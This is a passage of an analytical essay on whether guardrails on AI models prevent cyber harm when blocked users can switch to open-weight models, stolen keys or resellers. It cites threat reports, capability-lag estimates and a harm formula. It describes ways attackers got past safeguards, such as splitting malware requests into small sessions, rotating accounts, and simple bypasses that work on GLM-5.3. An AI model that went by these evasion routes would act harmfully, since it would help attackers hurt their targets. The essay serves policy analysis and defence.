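### Moves to open-weight models

The threat reports contain less about open-weight models. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to design a phone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform runs on local models in the customer's own facilities, so the ban stopped the consultant from using Claude for the design but didn't affect the platform itself. A China-based user who built targeting software for electronic warfare also used, alongside Claude, a model running on an internal network.

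Anthropic doesn't say that a refusal led to either arrangement. Both users relied on Claude for difficult engineering and had another model available for other work. None of these cases shows someone taking a refused coding request to an open-weight model. They wouldn't show this even if it were common, because a developer receives no record of what people do with a model on their own computers.

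### New accounts after a ban

Banned users often come back. Anthropic accuses operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, including software engineering. When Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. In another case, one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news.

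Having many accounts can also keep any one of them from looking suspicious. An Iranian malware author used free accounts in 16 separate organisations, each with a single user. Claude refused nine out of ten overtly malicious requests, but the guardrails were less consistent when the author split the work into smaller sessions. The author got a working surveillance program from Claude, so had no need to look for a more permissive model.

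Anthropic now tries to trace related accounts to the organisation behind them and ban all of those accounts together. It may also require users to prove their identity if it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country. These checks make a new account harder to get, but someone who can buy or steal a verified account may avoid them.

### Stolen and resold access

Programmers sometimes leave API keys in public code, phone apps or websites, and criminals search for them. Other criminals steal keys while breaking into a company for different reasons. Anthropic says all the stolen keys in its cases came from its customers' systems, not its own.

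Someone who steals a key can sell it, use it for his own work at the owner's expense or disguise his activity as the owner's. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. The activist mixed the campaign's requests with the owners' normal traffic and got into the systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

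When the developer reviews the suspicious activity, it traces it to a paying customer. Closing the account immediately may stop an innocent company's product from working, but the attacks will continue while the developer investigates.

The keys gave these attackers free computing power and helped them hide, but did not give them a model with weaker guardrails. They still got a great deal of help from Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models with ordinary guardrails in place, and attackers who get that much help have little reason to switch to another model.

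Other thieves do want looser guardrails. A Russian-speaking criminal broke into an AI vendor's testing system, stole its keys for several AI providers and automatically switched to using them. The same person then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic reports that every attempt failed. The company has also seen other groups try to reach restricted models through vendors, outside testers and trusted access programmes, so each approved organisation becomes another target for people who can't get approval.

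#### Resellers that serve a different model

Many stolen keys end up with unauthorised resellers, who sell cheap access and replace each key when it stops working. Their customers include people who want to hide and people who just want a discount.

One group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model, so that model's guardrails applied instead of Claude's. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Even customers who only wanted a lower price could therefore have lost their accounts.

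Anthropic accuses two of its Chinese competitors, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, of forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. DeepSeek allegedly targeted customers who were using certain coding tools.

If this is correct, someone who left Claude for Moonshot's Kimi after a refusal could have had the same request sent back to Claude. It would also cast doubt on some comparisons between models, because a researcher who measured Kimi's refusal rate through Moonshot's service during that period might have partly measured Claude's.

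The accusation comes from a competitor and has limited outside support. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, a post from 30 September 2026, describes an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. These findings support the claim that people connected with Moonshot were trying to copy American models, but not the claim that Moonshot secretly served Claude to its customers.

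### A study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show which patterns are common, and companies tend to publish the most striking cases. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a broader study for Anthropic, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched what each user did to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.

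Of these accounts, 560 (67%) sought help with developing malware, and 80% misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The study can't show whether people who use coding agents are more likely to be attackers, because it doesn't include honest users. If most people who write software with Claude use Claude Code, most of those who write malicious software probably do too.

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Among the accounts Anthropic had banned, those that used only the chat application, only the API or only coding tools had statistically indistinguishable scores.

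Technical skill and the number of techniques didn't predict risk much better. Their correlations with risk were 0.28 and 0.27, so each could account for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. What users asked for was a better predictor. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a network averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

High-risk users turned up on all the interfaces, which gives developers a reason not to guard any one of them more lightly than the others. But the study didn't track people who moved between interfaces or report how many also used other companies' models.

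Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for all the users Anthropic banned, let alone for attackers in general. Someone who met a refusal on the first day and switched to another company might never appear in the data. The study also treats each account as a separate person. One malware author spread their work across 16 organisations, so the 832 accounts may belong to considerably fewer people.

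### Honest users who leave

The evidence on whether honest users switch is anecdotal. Published complaints about Fable 5 show that false positives annoyed programmers and security researchers, but they don't show how many then switched to another company's model. Threat reports don't provide that number either, because they cover users the developer banned for misuse.

An AI developer could use its own records to compare customers whose harmless requests a classifier had blocked with similar customers who hadn't been blocked, and count how many in each group cancelled or sent fewer requests over the next month. This would still miss people who switch for only part of their work. A penetration tester might keep paying for Claude to do her ordinary programming but send every exploit request to a competitor, and Anthropic would count her as a customer it had kept.

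Such departures can also make a classifier look better than it is. If the people it blocks most often stop sending security requests, the number of mistaken blocks will fall even though the classifier hasn't improved. Complaints may fall too, because the users with the most to report have gone elsewhere.

### What one developer can't see

An AI company sees only the requests sent to its own models. A thief could ask one company's model for a program that collects documents and another company's model for the function that uploads them. Each company would see only half of the tool, so neither could connect the two requests by reviewing its accounts.

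The second company also lacks the history that made the first suspect the user, so someone with three weeks of blocked requests at one developer can start with a clean record at the next.

A developer can't easily tell what its guardrails have achieved. If malicious requests fall by half after it tightens a classifier, some attackers may have given up and others may have switched to another model or tool. The developer can't tell from its own records how many did each.

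Investigators sometimes learn that a user has switched, but usually because the user kept coming back, as the biology platform's developers did. Users who leave completely and say nothing don't appear in any of these reports, so the published cases overrepresent users who were careless or still needed the first model.

### What sharing information adds

Developers can learn some of what users do on other services by sharing their findings. They mostly exchange indicators, which are traces such as internet addresses and domain names that link accounts to an operation. They also describe patterns of behaviour, which remain useful after a user changes names and addresses.

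The best example of one developer helping another trace a user comes from Kenya. OpenAI noticed that someone it had dealt with before was active on its platform again, and it tipped off Anthropic. Anthropic investigated and found an account using Claude to produce batches of fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. Public reports can also help developers trace users. Anthropic published enough detail about the later influence operation on Claude for OpenAI to recognise the people involved and connect it to the 2024 operation on its own platform.

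Neither of these successes concerns code. OpenAI shared indicators with partners in all three of its coding cases from October 2025, but it doesn't report whether the partners found the same people on their own services. Sharing may have stopped some of these people from switching, but no published result confirms this.

The biology platform shows how limited the effect can be. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that had hidden the users' location, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities what it had found. The operator still came back, later using subscriptions under new identities. When someone moves to an open-weight model on a private computer, the original provider has no other company to warn.

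Sharing also carries a risk for honest users. If one company mistakes a penetration tester for a criminal and passes on her details, she could lose access to several models, including the one she would have switched to. The Kenyan case suggests a reasonable precaution, in which the company that receives a tip investigates it and bans the user only on the basis of its own findings.

Developers could use the same cooperation to measure switching. Under strict privacy rules, two companies could compare blocked users at one with new accounts at the other to estimate how many people move after a refusal and how many of those had a legitimate request. The estimate would miss everyone who went to a third company or an open-weight model, but it would tell developers more than the handful of cases they have now.

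## Whether switching makes guardrails pointless

If a second model writes the password stealer that the first one refused, the refusal seems to have achieved nothing, while the same guardrail goes on interrupting penetration testers and shop owners. The argument that guardrails are therefore pointless has four premises:

1. A substitute without the guardrail exists.
2. The substitute is as capable as the guarded model.
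3. Switching to it costs little.
4. Users whom the guardrail blocks do switch.

If all four are true, the guardrail prevents no harm and only burdens honest users.

People usually defend only part of this argument. Cyber Security News, a trade site, applied it to the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It argued that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, was a reason to doubt that blocking access to leading models would keep adversaries from developing similar abilities. According to Axios, Anthropic argued in June that other models could match what the reported bypass produced, but the company was objecting to the recall of its product, not to guardrails.

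In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini emphasise the burden on honest users. Their security firm, Hacktron, sells automated penetration tests. They consider it risky to depend on leading closed models because export controls or guardrails could suddenly make them useless for defensive work, so they test open-weight models as a possible replacement.

If a thief can switch to an equally good model without difficulty, so can a hospital's penetration tester, and the guardrail does little to hinder either of them. The claim that guardrails are a burden without a benefit therefore also assumes that honest users find switching harder than criminals do. That may often be true, since a hospital can forbid its contractors to send details of its network to an unapproved model, and a thief has no such rules to follow, but the assumption needs its own evidence.

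### Models without effective guardrails

If one model refuses a request, users can turn to another. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The security firm Irregular asked it to carry out 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, and it refused none of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple bypasses worked on GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic, which published the paper, competes with Zhipu and has a commercial reason to stress the contrast, but Irregular's result supports the same conclusion.

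Britain's AI Security Institute also met little resistance from two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in tests for its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. The institute calls the risk of misuse from highly capable open-weight models persistent and irreversible. A closed model with weak guardrails is a less lasting substitute because its developer can tighten the guardrails later.

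### How far behind the substitutes are

AISI compared the two open-weight models with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks that test particular skills, such as working out what a program does or finding a flaw in a website, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI therefore estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

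This range understates how far behind DeepSeek V4-Pro is. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best closed models for cyber work. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind. A model may also stall on the network because it can't sustain a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

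The research group Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January. On Epoch's index, which combines many tests, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That same month, CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

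Newer estimates exist for both cyber and general ability. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured general ability on 3 December and found a much smaller lag for the open-weight leader, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, had earlier tested offensive cyber skills on 291 tasks, and The Decoder reported the result in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

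| Estimate | Ability measured | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the leading American model | 177 days |
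| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber | Open models as a group | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from the method. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind a month later, although its score hadn't changed. The choice of tests matters too. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, a lag of four months could be closer to eight. The post also says private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models on other companies' servers, where they may perform worse.

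The lag in months doesn't measure how much weaker a substitute is. Lyptus Research measured the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, where length is the time a human expert would need. For the best models, this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If open models are 5.7 months behind, they can handle tasks about half as long. But the harm an attack does isn't necessarily proportional to its length, and the shorter attacks are enough for many criminals.

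Whether the substitute is as capable therefore depends on the request. Writing a simple password stealer probably doesn't require a leading model. Cyber Security News reports that GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Claude Mythos on one common kind of website flaw, which lets users see other people's records. But CAISI tested GLM-5.2 more broadly and found it significantly less capable at cyber work than the strongest closed American models. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3 in a joint preliminary assessment.

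On harder tasks, open-weight models catch up quickly, but closed models also improve quickly. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, close to the 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, and it was the best model on this test that spring. By September, OpenAI was reporting a perfect ExploitBench score for Astra, although it may have counted successes differently.

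### What defenders can do with the time

If a substitute will match a guarded model in five months, the guardrail can keep a new ability from most attackers for about that long. The delay helps only if defenders use the time. If the guardrail also stops the shop owner from checking her payment page, she will be no better prepared when the open-weight model arrives. The value of the delay therefore depends on verified access and on the defensive work that ordinary customers can still do.

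Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the main example of such a head start. The company gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. In the same post, they report that models with similar abilities now exist outside Anthropic's control, about five months after Mythos Preview. The count comes from Anthropic and covers flaws found, whether or not they have been fixed. Attackers can exploit a flaw until the software's owner has repaired it and users have installed the repair.

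Published fixes can also reveal flaws to attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the period between the publication of a fix and its delivery to users. In the paper's experiments, GLM-5.3 used published fixes to build working attacks on six successive versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 of computing each. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending. Defenders who use a head start to publish thousands of fixes may therefore help attackers with open-weight models, unless the fixes reach users quickly.

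Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers shorten the path from test versions to final releases and keep security fixes private until they can ship them. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days for an attack. For organisations that only use software, AISI repeats the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security and use AI for defence.

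### What switching costs

A programmer who reaches models through an API can often switch with little effort. Pedhapati and colleagues kept their own testing software unchanged and swapped in eight models to see which of 15 known flaws in a web application each would find. Cost doesn't prevent switching either. AISI estimates that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model was also the weakest, so an attacker might have to pay for many more attempts.

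A user who wants to escape a hosting company's supervision as well as the developer's has to run the model himself, and the largest models need hardware far more powerful and expensive than a home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the leading models within a year or less. A thief who insists on using his own PC may therefore face a longer lag than the one in the table.

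Switching is easy for a professional with suitable software and harder for a novice who knows only one chat application. The professional is also more likely to be able to do serious damage.

### Evidence from criminology

Criminologists have studied a similar question for decades. When a town puts better locks and lights on one street, burglars may move to the next, which researchers call *displacement*. But burglary may also decrease on the next street, perhaps because burglars don't know where the new measures end. Researchers call this *diffusion of benefits*.

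*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. Across 574 observations of whether crime had moved, it found displacement in 26% and diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime also fell beyond the measure's targets, in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guidance for police, adds that when displacement occurs, it tends to be smaller than the reduction in crime.

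Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) later reviewed police work concentrated on particular places, in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*. They concluded that displacement is "far from inevitable" and that diffusion of benefits appears more likely, though they couldn't test all of their findings statistically. Guerette and Bowers worked on both reviews, so the second isn't fully independent of the first.

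These results count against the assumption that people who meet an obstacle always find a way around it. The 26% figure is the share of observations in which researchers saw any displacement, not the share of blocked users who switch. Researchers could record displacement even when only a few offenders moved.

The analogy also fails in ways that make switching more likely. A burglar who moves to another neighbourhood has to learn its streets and find new targets. Someone who moves to another model can paste in the same request and keep the same target, because the model is only his tool. Software can also send a refused request to another model automatically, and the developers of one biology platform set theirs up to do this. Much of the research concerns ordinary local crime, some of it opportunistic, while a state's hacking unit has orders to carry out and won't give up after a refusal.

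Some users may still behave like the burglars in the studies. A teenager who asks for a password stealer out of curiosity might stop at the first refusal, or worry that the company has recorded his name. The refusal might also convince him that other models will refuse. Nobody has measured how common this is. It would be hard to measure because no one can count the requests people make to models on their own computers the way a criminologist can count burglaries in neighbouring streets.

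### A simple calculation

The premises combine in a formula. *G* is the harm a user could do with the guarded model's help, and *S* is the harm he could do with the substitute's. The guardrail blocks him with probability *p*, and if blocked, he switches with probability *q*.

Without the guardrail, the expected harm is *G*. With it, he gets through anyway with probability 1 − *p* and does harm *G*. With probability *p* × *q* he is blocked, switches and does harm *S*. If he is blocked and gives up, he does none. The expected harm is then (1 − *p*) × *G* + *p* × *q* × *S*, and subtracting this from *G* gives

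harm prevented per attempt = *p* × (*G* − *q* × *S*).

Suppose the guardrail blocks 90% of attempts, 80% of blocked users switch, and the substitute allows 7 units of harm compared with 10 for the guarded model. The guardrail then prevents 0.9 × (10 − 0.8 × 7) = 3.96 units per attempt, or about 40% of the possible harm. The table keeps *p* at 0.9 and *G* at 10, and all its numbers are invented.

| Situation | *q* | *S* | Harm prevented |
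|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute exists | – | 0 | 9.00 |
| Half of blocked users switch to a weaker model | 0.5 | 7 | 5.85 |
| Most switch to a weaker model | 0.8 | 7 | 3.96 |
| All switch to a weaker model | 1 | 7 | 2.70 |
| Most switch to an equal model | 0.8 | 10 | 1.80 |
| All switch to an equal model | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The guardrail is useless in the last row, where every blocked user switches and the substitute is just as good. If only one of these conditions holds, the guardrail still prevents some harm. Evidence that a substitute exists is therefore not enough to show that the guardrail is useless.

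The result can be negative. If an old guarded model refuses someone who then discovers a newer and more capable open-weight model, *S* is larger than *G*. With *S* at 12 and everyone switching, the guardrail adds 1.8 units of harm per attempt. This is a reason to be careful about strict guardrails on models that open-weight models have already surpassed.

#### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the harm to honest users whose requests are blocked by mistake. The classifier in the earlier example blocked about twenty harmless requests for every harmful one. At that rate, if the guardrail prevents 3.96 units of harm per harmful attempt, it does more harm than good once each mistaken block causes over 0.2 units of harm, a fiftieth of the harm from a successful attack. Most mistaken blocks delay a programmer by a few minutes, but one that leaves a hospital's server unrepaired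 could do much more harm.

The argument that switching makes guardrails pointless also leaves out detection. When someone asks a closed model for malware, the developer may notice, ban the account and warn possible victims, even if the model never refuses. The developer loses that chance if the user switches to a model on his own computer, so a guardrail can help by exposing an attacker or hurt by prompting him to switch.

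Averages can also mislead badly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 of 100 attempts come from casual users and 10 from determined attackers.

| | Casual users | Determined attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 90 | 10 |
| Chance of being blocked (*p*) | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Chance of switching (*q*) | 0.3 | 1 |
| Harm with the guarded model (*G*) | 1 | 100 |
| Harm with the substitute (*S*) | 0.7 | 90 |
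| Harm prevented per attempt | 0.75 | 5 |

The guardrail prevents about 118 of 1,090 units of harm, or 11%. Averaging each quantity over all 100 attempts before applying the formula would give about 664 units. That estimate is too high because the attackers who can do the most harm are also the most likely to get past the guardrail or switch. A developer could therefore truthfully report that the guardrail blocks 90% of malicious requests even though it prevents only a small part of the harm.

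### Four policies that follow from substitutes

People who accept that substitutes weaken guardrails disagree about what developers should do. Some conclude that developers should loosen the guardrails. This makes sense for help that is freely available elsewhere, where *S* is close to *G* and guardrails greatly hinder honest programmers. Katie Moussouris also argues for loosening them, but her reason is that defenders need the help, which doesn't depend on substitutes.

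An unguarded model may be able to replace a guarded one for only some tasks. If a developer removed all its guardrails because GLM-5.3 can write ordinary malware, it would also give users abilities that GLM-5.3 lacks. This would weaken other developers' guardrails too, because users refused by their models could switch to a better substitute than GLM-5.3.

A narrower policy is to restrict only what a model adds to the available alternatives. Anthropic does this when it blocks searches for flaws that other models can't easily find, and its scale for rating bypasses uses capability gain in the same way. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) makes the related proposal that regulators should evaluate and control specific high-risk capabilities instead of entire models. In the formula, restricting only what a model adds puts guardrails where *G* − *S* is largest, so they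 prevent the most harm for each honest user they inconvenience.

Someone has to keep measuring *S*, which is difficult. Published estimates of the lag range from three to eight months, and the gap depends on the task. A scanner may match a leading model at finding common website flaws, while a browser attack is still beyond an open-weight model. Tests can also overstate a substitute's ability, which could lead a developer to loosen a guardrail too early. In Irregular's tests of finding planted flaws, code that GLM-5.3 had memorised contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that the firm examined, so its score may be a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar software. Closed models showed the same behaviour.

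Under the policy, each developer's rules also depend on those of the least careful one. If one company releases a dangerous ability without guardrails, the others have less reason to keep theirs.

Coordination addresses this directly. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic promised to work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation. It wants strong regulation to follow, applied equally to all leading developers. Suppose a blocked user's best option is a rival's closed model with *S* = 9. With the same *p*, *q* and *G* as before, the guardrail prevents 2.52 units. If the rival adopts equally strong guardrails and the next best option is an open-weight model with *S* = 7, the figure rises to 3.96. It may be slightly higher, because some users will give up instead of switching twice.

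In this example, coordination prevents more harm than a better classifier would. With *S* still at 9, raising the chance of a block from 90% to 99% would only raise the harm prevented from 2.52 to 2.77 units. But companies that agree on the same limits may also make the same mistakes, so a penetration tester wrongly refused by one company would have fewer other tools to use.

Agreements among closed developers don't remove open-weight models, so some people want governments to regulate those too. A government could require tests before release, or forbid releasing the weights of models with certain dangerous abilities. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* says the EU's AI Act has gaps because many ordinary security measures stop working once a developer no longer controls its model. It still argues for a pragmatic reading of the rules, defensive AI, and international sharing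 of threat information, so that regulation doesn't unduly stifle open development.

Open-weight models have considerable benefits. AISI points out that organisations can run them privately, adapt them and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. Hacktron's interest in these models also shows why defenders who dislike a closed developer's guardrails might oppose restrictions on open-weight models.

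In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) questions whether the danger justifies the alarm. He had argued a few weeks earlier that if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden change in risk. His evidence was that little seemed to have happened in the month after Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights. By the end of October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, he still mostly held this view, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

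His evidence can't show what would have happened in April, because defenders had months to repair software between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. A quiet September could mean that the danger had been exaggerated or that the delay had helped. The October disclosures are just as ambiguous, because a defender may have found a disclosed flaw first.

Even a government convinced of the danger can restrict only some of the substitutes. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index Raschka used, and Amazon Ergo 323. An American rule against models like Ergo would barely reduce *S* for a user who could download Kimi instead. An agreement between the United States and China could do more, but only for future models.
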